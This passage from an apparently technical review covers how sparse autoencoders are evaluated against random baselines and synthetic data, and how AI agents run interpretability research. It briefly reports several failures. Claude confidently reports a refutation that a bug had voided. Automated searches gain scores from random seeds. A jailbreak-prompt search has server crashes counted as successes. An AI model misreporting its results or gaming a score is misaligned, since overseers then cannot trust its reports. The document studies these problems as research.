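None of these scores shows whether an SAE has found the right features, because nobody knows what the right features are. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active ones, though nobody knows either number for a real network.

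When all 3,200 features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. BatchTopK, one of the three, recovered 3 features, while the fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's result to its strict limit on the number of latents active on each input, whereas BatchTopK limits only the average.

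In a more realistic version, some features were active on about 6% of inputs and others on only 3 in a million. All four types of SAE now explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered 7 to 9% of the features, TopK recovered 43%, and nearly all the recovered features were common ones. Part of the failure may be because the SAEs had so few examples of the rarest features to learn from. Even so, an SAE that found about 1,400 features explained the same share of the variance as one that found fewer than 300, so explained variance is a poor guide to how many features an SAE has recovered.

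On real activations, frozen versions of TopK also scored close to the trained version. Korznikov and colleagues take this to suggest that TopK's better recovery was an artifact of the simplified setup. That doesn't follow from the similar scores alone, because if the standard scores can't confirm that an SAE has recovered the features, they can't rule it out either. Chanin and others have since built artificial data with more realistic structure to test which results carry over.

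### What a tie with a baseline means

A score is evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that it would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. If someone thinks an SAE is 60% likely to have found real features, and an SAE that hadn't found them would be just as likely to get a label score of 0.90, then seeing that score should leave their estimate at 60%. A tie with a random baseline therefore removes a reason to believe that the latents are real features, but it isn't evidence that they aren't.

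Both groups of critics accept this. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs miss what trained networks have learned.

Tests of single latents may also be unfair to SAEs if features belong to groups of latents. Korznikov and colleagues defend these tests on the grounds that researchers label and steer latents one at a time. They also found that the best baseline stayed within 3 to 8% of the trained SAE when probes could use five latents. That test could still miss patterns that involve more than five.

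Random baselines can show when a score doesn't depend on learned structure, but they aren't designed to test whether the SAE has divided that structure correctly. The absorbed latent that is active on words starting with S, except "short", could easily beat a random latent because it reflects real information about spelling, even though the exception comes from the SAE's training. The latents that cover stretches of the line-length curve would probably pass as well.

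### Controls on a single finding

The same approach works on individual claims. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) asked why GPT-2 small sometimes fails the Mary and John task. The first word the model produced was the right name on 79.7% of 300 prompts. They ran the activations through a published SAE with 24,576 latents and looked for latents that behaved differently on the 61 failures.

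The clearest difference was in latent 17,491, whose activation averaged 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Its automatic label was about cryptographic keys. The prompts used eight objects, such as a drink, a book and "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. This suggested that the word "keys" activates a cryptography feature, which disrupts the search for the right name.

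Moghadasi and Ghaderi then ran three controls:

1. They switched the latent off. If it were causing the failures, accuracy on the "keys" prompts should have risen. It went from 6.7% to 4.4%, which is a change of one prompt.
2. They predicted failure from the raw activations, without the SAE. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this scored 0.929. The 100 best latents scored 0.927, and latent 17,491 alone scored 0.839.
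3. They repeated the analysis on five random sets of prompts. The failure rate on "keys" prompts was always between 75% and 93%, but latent 17,491 came first in only one of the five sets.

The effect of the word is real, but little evidence still supports the explanation in terms of the latent. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the "keys" prompts, the number of latents significantly associated with failure fell from 146 to 5, so most of the apparent findings had reflected a choice of word.

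The controls vary in strength. The change of top latent is weaker evidence than it seems, because the latents that ranked first in the other sets were all among the five strongest in the original set, with nearly equal effects. The five runs also used the same SAE, so they don't test whether the latent would reappear if the SAE were retrained. Switching off one latent rules out only the simplest causal explanation, since several latents could carry the same signal. The result also isn't evidence against the SAE, which may have represented the word "keys" quite accurately.

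### Why agents could run these tests

Most of the work in these studies is mechanical. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, whose title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, sets out a general recipe. The researcher chooses a number that measures how good an explanation is, applies the same method to $B$ randomized networks, and counts how many of them, $m$, do at least as well as the real one. The p-value is

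$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + m}{B + 1}$$

If none of 19 random networks does as well as the trained network, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. This test works for a probe, a circuit or a dictionary, and researchers can use it without deciding what a feature is.

Testing many latents at once takes a lot of computation. With a simple correction for 24,576 tests, an agent would need almost half a million random networks for even the strongest latent to count as significant. It can avoid most of this computation by comparing the strongest latent in the real network with the strongest one in each random network.

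The tests are also easy to reuse. Korznikov and colleagues give a checklist for anyone who proposes a new kind of SAE: train the three baselines on the same data, score them on the same tests, repeat with several random starting points, and report the gap on each test separately. Training one SAE took them about 12 hours on one GPU, so training a new SAE and its three baselines three times each would take about 144 GPU-hours. The GPT-2 audit took only about 20 minutes on a laptop, plus up to 10 minutes for each control.

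The history of the random-network test suggests that finding flaws has been slow partly for lack of labor. Anthropic published the idea in 2023, using a one-layer model, and Heap and colleagues extended it to many layers of larger models in 2025. The extension required more experiments but no great conceptual advance, and AI agents could shorten this kind of delay.

An agent running these tests would still need some judgment, mainly about what to randomize. If it had tried only the fully frozen decoder, it would have found that the baseline scored 0.55 on causal editing against 0.72 for the trained autoencoder, and it might have concluded that the test works well. With the soft-frozen decoder, it would have found a tie.

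People designed and ran all of these studies. The papers describe using language models only to label latents and score the labels. The studies are evidence that agents could do this work, since the steps are explicit and take few resources to repeat, but not that agents have done it or would choose to. Moghadasi and Ghaderi had already written down the cryptography explanation when they ran the controls that undermined it. An agent with the same pipeline and no instruction to run controls could have stopped before that step and reported a clear label, a very large effect and a tiny p-value.

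## Experiments on synthetic data where the true features are known

In March 2026, Chanin asked Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, to build better SAEs and left it running overnight (*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, 2026). Claude ran a long series of experiments with little human help. It used artificial data with planted features, so Chanin could compare every dictionary with the true features.

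### The benchmark

The data come from SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, wanted data closer to a language model's activations than the simpler artificial sets that Korznikov and colleagues and others had used. Their program draws 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions and builds each activation vector as a sum:

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength in this sample (zero if the feature is absent), and $b$ is a constant. About 34 features are active in an average sample.

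Several things make the features hard to find. The most common occur in up to 40% of samples and the rarest in about 0.05%. Two-thirds of the features belong to trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, just as a golden retriever has to be a dog. Some features tend to occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the features' directions overlap about as much as those of a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

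The SAEs have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of true features, because real dictionaries are probably too small too. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single GPU.

The F1 score measures whether latents are active at the right times. The program pairs each latent with the true feature it matches best. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's activations in which the feature is really present, and recall $R$ is the share of the feature's occurrences in which the latent is active. The score is the average over latents of

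$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Plain accuracy would not be a useful measure here, because a latent that never activated would have 99.95% accuracy on the rarest features but an F1 of 0.

The other main score, MCC, measures whether latents point in the right directions. The program pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs that make the total similarity as high as possible, and averages their cosine similarities. (The letters stand for "mean correlation coefficient", although the score is a mean cosine similarity.)

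The best existing design was the Matryoshka SAE, which contains nested dictionaries. The first 128 latents, the first 512, the first 2,048 and the full set must each reconstruct the activations on its own. It reached an F1 of 0.88 and an MCC of 0.78. Logistic regression probes, which learn from the correct answers for each feature, reached an F1 of 0.974.

### Two days of automated research

Chanin wrote a task file, told Claude to follow it, and ran that prompt in a loop. In each round, or "sprint", Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment and wrote a report. Claude could read the reports from earlier sprints. Chanin occasionally added ideas to the task file or removed them.

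By morning, F1 had risen from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day it reached 0.97, level with the probes, and MCC had risen from 0.78 to 0.84. Five changes produced these gains:

| Change | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|
| Start training with more active latents and gradually reduce the number | An option in Chanin's code that Claude tried unprompted |
| Stop the intermediate nested dictionaries from influencing the training of smaller ones | An option in Chanin's code, with a hint from him |
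| Let the encoder correct its first guess (the LISTA encoder) | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
| Give slightly more weight to badly reconstructed samples | Claude, from a paper about rare concepts |
| Sort the latents by how often they are active before forming the nested dictionaries | Chanin |

Claude found both of its own ideas by searching the literature. One of them, giving extra weight to bad samples, made very little difference. Claude's strongest contribution was the LISTA encoder, which Chanin says improved performance by a few percentage points.

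An MCC of 0.84 is near the practical limit for a dictionary with a quarter of the necessary entries, even though it is lower than the F1 of 0.97 and a similarity of 0.84 means an angle of about 33°. When Chanin gave a decoder of this size the true feature activations, so that it only had to learn directions, its MCC was about 0.87. Claude had therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between 0.78 and that limit.

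### An encoder that corrects its first guess

An ordinary SAE encoder makes one pass over the input, so interference from one feature can activate latents for others. Sparse coding handles this by repeatedly correcting an estimate of the active features, which is slow. LISTA (Gregor and LeCun, 2010) trains a network to make the corrections in fewer steps. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), 10 to 20 learned steps can match more than 100 steps of a standard algorithm.

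Claude's version makes only one correction:

1. The encoder gives every latent a score and keeps the highest ones, as in an ordinary SAE.
2. The decoder rebuilds the input from these latents. Subtracting the result from the input leaves a residual, which is what the first guess got wrong.
3. The encoder processes the residual to produce a correction for each latent.
4. The program adds 0.3 times the correction to the original scores and again keeps the highest.

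For example, suppose latents A and B have directions of length 1 with a dot product of 0.5, and the input contains only feature A, at strength 1. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and that both latents pass the first selection.

| | Latent A (feature present) | Latent B (feature absent) |
|---|---|---|
| First score | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correction | −0.25 | −0.5 |
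| Score after adding 0.3 × correction | 0.925 | 0.35 |
| Leave-one-out score | 0.75 | 0 |

The correction lowers B's score by 30% and A's by only 7.5%, so the second selection is more likely to drop B.

The last row shows a different solution to the same problem. In the comments on Chanin's post, another researcher reported that a group of Claude agents had worked on the same task two weeks earlier and reached an F1 of 0.989. Their method, leave-one-out refinement, works on a trained SAE. It removes one active latent at a time and measures how much of that latent's direction is missing from the reconstruction. Nothing is missing when B is removed, so B scores 0 and the method switches it off. This removed about a third of the active latents. The method doesn't change the latents' directions, so it can't raise MCC.

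The refinement's score of 0.989 is higher than the probes' 0.974, even though the probes were trained on the correct answers. The refinement can do better because it accounts for the other features that could explain the input, while each probe scores its own feature separately in a single pass. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* that a single-layer encoder generally can't compute the exact probability that a feature is present when its direction overlaps with another feature's.

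Chanin had never heard of LISTA and was impressed that Claude thought of using it. He adds that the idea would probably be obvious to someone who knew both fields, and a commenter noted that interpretability researchers had already tried such algorithms in 2024. So Claude mostly contributed broad reading and the labor of trying things out, and testing many suspected artifacts would require the same.

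### A false refutation

Claude was less reliable at interpreting its results. In one sprint, a bug prevented the experiment from testing anything, but Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It found the mistake only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running, and then it repeated the sprint.

A false refutation is harder to notice than a false success, which may come to light when later experiments build on it. A refutation gives everyone a reason to stop testing the idea, including the agent when it next reads its own reports. A bug that keeps a change from running is easy to guard against, because if the trained SAE is identical with and without the change, given the same random seed, the change probably never ran. Subtler errors, such as the misread measurements in *SAEScientist-Bench*, are harder to catch.

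Claude also tended to keep building on the first things that worked, so its experiments were far from independent. Chanin had to push it towards different ideas, and he suspects that seeing its past sprints biased it.

Later systems include safeguards against both problems. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Sakana AI in which one agent writes a falsifiable hypothesis and a plan, and another carries out the plan and checks the work against fixed criteria. The system can also clear the agents' memory at intervals so that old results don't bias new ideas. It verifies that the final evaluation uses different data from the search, which addresses another weakness of Chanin's experiment.

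### Climbing noise

Claude optimized the same score that Chanin reported at the end. A commenter objected that many supposed gains from automated research are probably noise, because agents can try far more ideas than people and keep whichever happens to score best. The commenter mentioned an automated search by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which the last improvement was a change of random seed. Chanin agreed that this was probably happening in his study too, but he thought the work would be worthwhile even if 90% of it were noise, as long as the rest contained something insightful.

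The commenter co-wrote *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which gives a measured example. Kramár and colleagues wanted probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They generated about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the highest-scoring versions. Scores improved sharply early in the search, which they attribute to "climbing randomness", because some random seeds happen to score well on the chosen measure.

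On separate test data, the gain was smaller than the search had suggested, but error still fell from 3.53% for the starting design to 2.53% for the best design the search found. That closed about half of the gap to the best performance Kramár and colleagues thought a probe could reach. A probe designed by people did about equally well. In a related search for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, AlphaEvolve found very long prompts that crashed the server, and the scoring program counted the crashes as successes. Kramár and colleagues recommend scoring each design with several random seeds and tracking measures that the search isn't optimizing.

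If an agent tests 100 changes that make no difference, once each, luck alone will typically make the best one look about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. With 2,500 changes, the figure is about 3.5.

Repeated training runs of the same design get almost identical scores on SynthSAEBench, so random variation between runs can't explain a rise in F1 from 0.88 to 0.97. It might explain the tiny gain from giving badly reconstructed samples more weight. More seriously, Chanin suspects that Claude found changes that suit this particular synthetic dataset.

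Noise is a much bigger problem on real models. In his later audit, Chanin scored one unchanged SAE five times on sparse probing with a single latent, and the standard deviation was 0.009. The best of 100 useless changes would therefore look about 0.02 better from scoring noise alone, and differences in SAE quality between training runs add more noise.

### Cheap ideas and expensive tests

Claude's work cost Chanin very little. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, training one SAE on the synthetic data costs about $1. But Chanin estimates that testing one change properly on a real language model can easily cost more than $1,000 in computing, which was too much for an independent researcher to spend without a strong reason to expect clear results.

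Most of the work is repetition. A fair comparison needs several training runs at several levels of sparsity, and the standard tests may still give conflicting results. In the audit, Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, with three training runs each. Only 7 of 34 measures could confidently distinguish the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several other measures, the best variant changed from one set of runs to the next. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many runs.

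With a budget of $10,000, a lab can test about ten ideas on real models, no matter how many its agents propose. More ideas help only if cheap tests on synthetic data can pick out the promising ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of ideas would help on real models, and that the synthetic test passes 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Then about 17% of the ideas that pass would help, and testing ten of them on real models would find 1.7 good ideas on average, compared with 0.5 if the ten were picked at random from all the ideas.

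The evidence so far is mixed on how informative synthetic tests are. Chanin found that the LISTA encoder seemed to break on language models at Claude's setting of 0.3. At lower settings, he couldn't tell its effect from noise.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, tried a multi-step encoder based on the same 2010 paper. The encoder was crucial to their results on synthetic data, but on activations from the language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2, it made SAEs less consistent from one training run to the next. It still gave the lowest reconstruction error on the language model.

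Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had already seen good reconstruction alongside worse latents in synthetic data. They tested an SAE that chooses its latents one at a time, each based on what the previous ones left unexplained. As they increased the overlap between directions, the SAE's reconstruction improved but its F1 and MCC fell, because it was using accidental overlaps to rebuild the input. The same thing seemed to happen when Claude's encoder made more than three corrections. On a real network, where F1 and MCC aren't available, an agent that optimized reconstruction could have mistaken these changes for progress.

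In October 2026, Vafaii and colleagues, who include Chanin, reported a more encouraging result. They built an SAE that repeatedly corrects its estimates, and they adjusted its training so that it learns rare features no more slowly than common ones. It did well on SynthSAEBench and then beat the comparison SAEs on Gemma-2-2B in both sparse probing and causal editing. In sparse probing, it matched published SAEs after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for those SAEs.

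So gains on synthetic data can carry over to real models, at least for a method derived from a general theory. This is weaker evidence that changes an agent finds by trial and error on one benchmark would carry over too. Needing less data could also reduce the computation needed for comparisons on real models, but by less than the reduction in tokens, because repeated correction takes more computation per token.

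### What synthetic data can refute

Planted features can show unusually clearly that an SAE design or a score is flawed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test, meaning that an SAE design that fails when features really are straight directions is very unlikely to work on a language model. In his audit, Chanin built a perfect dictionary, with the true directions and latents that were active exactly when the true features were. One of the two tests that had scored SAEs lower as training went on also ranked this dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

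No result on SynthSAEBench can be evidence against the superposition hypothesis, because the benchmark makes every activation by adding up overlapping directions. It tests only whether an SAE works on data of this kind, so a failure to find the directions is a fault in the SAE. Benchmarks that plant known parts in a network's weights have a similar limit.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that SAEs perform imperfectly even on synthetic data where the representation hypothesis is true, so imperfect performance on a language model doesn't show that the hypothesis is false. But their conclusion that the bottleneck is in SAEs and their training, "not in the representation hypothesis", is too strong. In a real network, the SAEs could work badly and the features could also not be straight directions.

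SynthSAEBench also reports that its synthetic data reproduces several findings from language models, such as Matryoshka SAEs having the best latents despite poor reconstruction. As with scores that tie with a random baseline, this match is no evidence for the hypothesis if data with curved features would produce the same findings just as often.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest finding out by building synthetic data under rival hypotheses and seeing which data make SAEs train as they do on language models. Agents could do much of this work, since each training run takes little compute and several of the rival hypotheses are already written down.

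A commenter on Chanin's post suggested a more limited use of agents. A second Claude would search for versions of SynthSAEBench on which the first Claude's method breaks or does worse than existing designs. Chanin was already planning a suite of varied synthetic datasets. In the audit, Chanin found that the correlation between scores on one standard test and the true quality of the directions ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable versions of the data, so an agent that worked on only one version could easily reach a conclusion that doesn't hold on another.

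The second agent would need limits, as the commenter recognized, because almost any method fails if the data is strange enough. Researchers could set some of these limits by measuring real activations, for example how strongly they vary. But nobody knows how many features a language model has or how much they overlap, so people would still have to decide which failures matter.

The agent would also have to be free to change more than the benchmark's settings. Varying the frequencies, correlations and hierarchies would test whether Claude's encoder is robust, but every feature would still be a straight direction. To test whether directions are the right unit, the agent would have to write a new generator, for example one that places a feature along a curve like the one for line length. It would also need a new score, because MCC compares each latent with a single true direction, which a curved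 feature doesn't have.

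## AI agents that check explanations of real model components

A real network has no planted features, so researchers usually score an agent's explanations by comparing them with published ones. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues did this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) for six published circuits in four language models. Two of the circuits perform the Mary and John task, one in GPT-2 small and the other in Pythia-160M. The rest complete acronyms, choose a year later than a given one, recall an object's color, or recall which object is in which box.

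The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 example prompts and a list of the circuit's components, mostly attention heads. It had to work out what each component did. In each round, it analyzed the latest results, proposed three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It could patch activations, look up how much attention a head gives each earlier token, and use the logit lens, which converts activations partway through the network into a prediction of the next token. Claude then grouped the components by role, and GPT-5 matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions.

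The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each analysis of a component. For comparison, Haklay and colleagues gave Claude the results of a fixed set of experiments and had it explain each component in a single pass. These explanations matched the published ones about as well as the agent's did.

Designing its own experiments therefore brought the agent no closer to the published answers. But the score measures only agreement with those answers. For one of GPT-2 small's name mover heads, the agent tried sentences with other verbs, with three people, and with companies in place of people. It concluded that the head picks out human recipients and doesn't respond to companies. If that is right, it adds detail to the published label but earns no extra credit. An agent that corrected a mistaken label would lose points.

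### A doubtful label

Head 2.6 of Pythia-160M (head 6 in layer 2) is a small example. An earlier study of the Mary and John circuit had labeled it a previous-token head, which copies information to each position from the token before it.

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", head 2.6 would record at "went" that the previous word was "John". At the second "John", induction heads would find that record at "went", which would signal that "John" is a repeat. The published circuit has three induction heads and no other previous-token head, so much of this account depends on head 2.6 being labeled correctly.

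The agent's experiments didn't consistently show the expected attention pattern. Haklay and colleagues then ran the model on 150 passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The margin of error with 150 passages is about 8 percentage points, so even allowing for sampling error, the label doesn't describe what the head usually does.

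The label could still be right for the sentences in the original study, which weren't ordinary web text. The 42% figure is also much higher than it would be for a head that ignored word order, so the head does seem to favor the previous token somewhat. The label is probably incomplete rather than false. Even so, this is the clearest case so far of automation exposing a doubtful label. During a routine run, the agent reached a different conclusion from the literature, and a quick check supported the agent's conclusion, but people had to notice the disagreement and decide it was worth checking.

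In a similar case from the box task, the original study had labeled 40 heads in LLaMA-7B as "value fetchers", which find the right object and copy it to the output. Both the agent and the one-shot baseline described several of these heads differently. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples, and some didn't behave like value fetchers. One test looked for heads whose replacement made the right answer more likely, when replacing a value fetcher should make it less likely. Since the one-shot baseline also gave different descriptions, finding the problem didn't depend on the agent's ability to design experiments.

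### Answers the model already knew

Another weakness of replication tests is that the answer may be in the agent's training data. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small without running any experiments, and it listed the roles and many of the exact heads. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced parts of the circuit from memory.

This was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognizing the task during the analysis, and most of its explanations avoided the original terminology. It also made mistakes despite knowing the published answer. For the box task, it said it didn't recognize the circuit but still guessed a procedure much like the published one.

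An agent that has memorized the published label is more likely to repeat that label. Its agreement is therefore weak evidence that the label is right, and it might miss an old mistake that its own experiments could have revealed. Memorization is unlikely to explain a disagreement like the one over head 2.6.

To find out how much Claude relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues replaced each result from the Mary and John task with a mixture:

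$$(1 - \alpha)\cdot\text{real result} + \alpha\cdot\text{scrambled result}$$

The agent receives the real data at $\alpha = 0$ and only scrambled data at $\alpha = 1$. Accuracy barely changed until $\alpha$ passed 0.7, then fell sharply. The drop shows that Claude wasn't working from memory alone. The stable accuracy before the drop is harder to interpret, because 70% scrambling leaves more information than one might expect.

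Suppose a head gives the right token 0.82 of its attention and nine other tokens 0.02 each. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the right token's attention typically drops to 0.26 on a single prompt, and some wrong token's rises to 0.58. But if the scrambling differs from prompt to prompt, the right token averages about 0.32 over many prompts and each wrong one about 0.08. A careful analyst could therefore still find the pattern, and so could a model with prior information about it.

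### Swapping components' weights

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a check that doesn't use published answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. Each head has two sets of weights that a researcher can swap separately. The KQ weights determine which tokens the head attends to, and the OV weights determine what it copies from them. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

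$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change after the swap. It is zero if they don't change.

A silhouette score then measures how well a grouping fits these distances. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's score is

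$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A head with $a$ = 0.1 and $b$ = 0.2 scores 0.5. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. The score for the whole grouping is the average over heads. Haklay and colleagues calculated it for five of the six circuits:

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
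| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Object colors | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The experts' published groups always scored better than random ones, which gives them some independent support. The agent's groups also beat random ones but were usually looser than the published groups. But in three circuits, the agent's best run scored higher than the published groups. Either the published groups could be improved or the measure is imperfect, and the scores alone don't show which.

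The measure may be unreliable, because two heads that hardly affect the output would look interchangeable even if they did different things. Haklay and colleagues found that groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to match the published ones more closely in four circuits, but they found almost no relationship in Pythia-160M. They present the method as a proof of concept. Its main advantage is that an agent can't pass the test by remembering a paper.

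### Circuits with known roles

Another way to avoid memorization is to use networks whose circuits are known but not famous. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. One transformer reports what fraction of the tokens so far were "x", using one component to mark each "x" and another to average the marks. Khan and colleagues wrote down the role of each of the 163 components, and left out the Mary and John task because models may have memorized it.

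Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the network. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, up to three times. They ran it with four language models, then tried three of them on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model from Meta.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
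|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category of role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Soundness of planned tests (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code runs without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Llama components described correctly | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | not run |

Always guessing the most common of the five role categories would have been right 44% of the time. The agents clearly did better than that, but their descriptions were often wrong or only partly right.

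The agents had more difficulty testing hypotheses than coming up with them. In a sample that people checked, the hypotheses from the three stronger models almost always followed from what the agent had observed. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run, while Claude wrote reliable code for weaker tests.

Gemini wrote the best descriptions for the small networks but the worst for Llama. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the logit lens showed the answer there, even when interventions showed the component had little effect. One circuit is too few to rank the models, but a good score on networks with known answers evidently doesn't guarantee good work on a real one.

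Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It identified the circuit's overall task as often as HyVE did with the same model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases. In another 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. You couldn't tell from a score based on the final answer whether the agent had tested its explanation.

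### Counterexamples to labels

An agent can test an SAE latent's label by writing new text that might prove it wrong. If the latent responds to Python file handling, almost any label for it will distinguish a Python script from a recipe, but Python code that never touches a file is a much harder test. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, introduced a method that uses similarity to search for such close negatives. They report that these harder tests expose biases in existing labeling methods, whose explanations tend to be too broad.

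Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, applied the idea to prominent claims about "reasoning features". Several studies had used this term for latents that they found to be more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Ma and colleagues selected candidates the same way, taking the 100 latents with the largest difference in activity for each combination of model, layer and dataset, and then tested them in two stages.

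First, they took a few of the words that each latent responds to most strongly, such as "wait" or "let", and inserted them into text with no reasoning in it. Depending on the combination, this significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the candidates. These figures are somewhat generous because they include small effects and use each latent's strongest response across several ways of inserting the words. In the main results, the share with large effects was 23% to 66%.

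Gemini 3 Pro then tried to break the reasoning label for up to 20 of the remaining latents in each combination:

1. Gemini looked at a latent's most activating words and passages and guessed what pattern it detects.
2. It wrote text that has the pattern but no reasoning, such as a chatty complaint about a noisy coffee machine. This counted as a counterexample if the latent reached more than half of its highest activation on the original reasoning texts.
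3. It paraphrased reasoning passages to keep the meaning and change the wording. These counted if activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum.
4. It repeated the process up to ten times, stopping early once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

The procedure classified none of the 248 latents as reasoning features, and it rejected 236 with high confidence. Each combination took about three hours on one GPU, which shows that a model can use little compute to attempt refutations that would take people weeks.

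The strength of the 0 out of 248 result as evidence depends on how often the same procedure would reject a good label, since a persistent search can find exceptions to almost any description. Running the procedure on latents with well-established labels, or on planted features, would give this false-alarm rate. Gemini also wrote the counterexamples, so a wrong criterion for what counts as reasoning could affect all 248 cases.

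Ma and colleagues suggest why SAEs might produce latents like these, and their explanation concerns the dictionary as well as the labels. Suppose reasoning text has a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", along one direction, while the reasoning itself varies across many others. In a simplified SAE whose directions are at right angles, the sparsity penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from each activation and sets anything smaller to zero. With $\lambda$ = 0.4, a cue of strength 1 is reduced to 0.8. If the reasoning also has a total strength of about 1 but is spread over 100 directions, each part is typically about 0.1, so most parts are set to zero. Ma and colleagues prove a bound that implies at most about 5% of the reasoning's squared strength survives on average.

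A dictionary could therefore capture the cue and miss the reasoning, even if the network represents both. The network may still represent reasoning even though the labels failed, and Ma and colleagues accept that this representation may be spread across many latents or be nonlinear.

### Agents that revise their own labels

The FeatureExplainer agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* uses counterexamples to improve labels. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that should not, then ranks the hypotheses on seven measures. In one case, the original label was about understanding technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the latent responded to informal French.

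Across many latents, one of the revised labels ranked above the original 64% of the time with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude Sonnet 4. These rates are weak evidence of improvement because the agent could make up to four revisions. If four revisions and the original were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The French example is good evidence that the agent can correct a label, but the win rates don't show that it usually does.

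*Automating interpretability with agents* found no overall gain from using an agent that could test hypotheses and steer the model. The agent scored 81.6% on 27 latents, compared with 83.8% for one-shot labels. Human experts scored 67.6%, partly because the scoring model had trouble applying their careful qualifications. For example, the short label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on one of the tests, while an expert's label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%.

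In *SAEScientist-Bench*, agents start with a concept and look for its latent. The benchmark scores how strongly the chosen latent responds to the concept, how well it separates relevant from irrelevant text, and whether adding its direction to the activations makes the model write about the concept. The best of ten agents averaged 66 on a scale from 0 to about 133, compared with 86 for latents that experts had chosen. The best agent nearly matched the experts at separating texts, with 93 against 99, but the best score for steering the model's output was 31 against the experts' 58.

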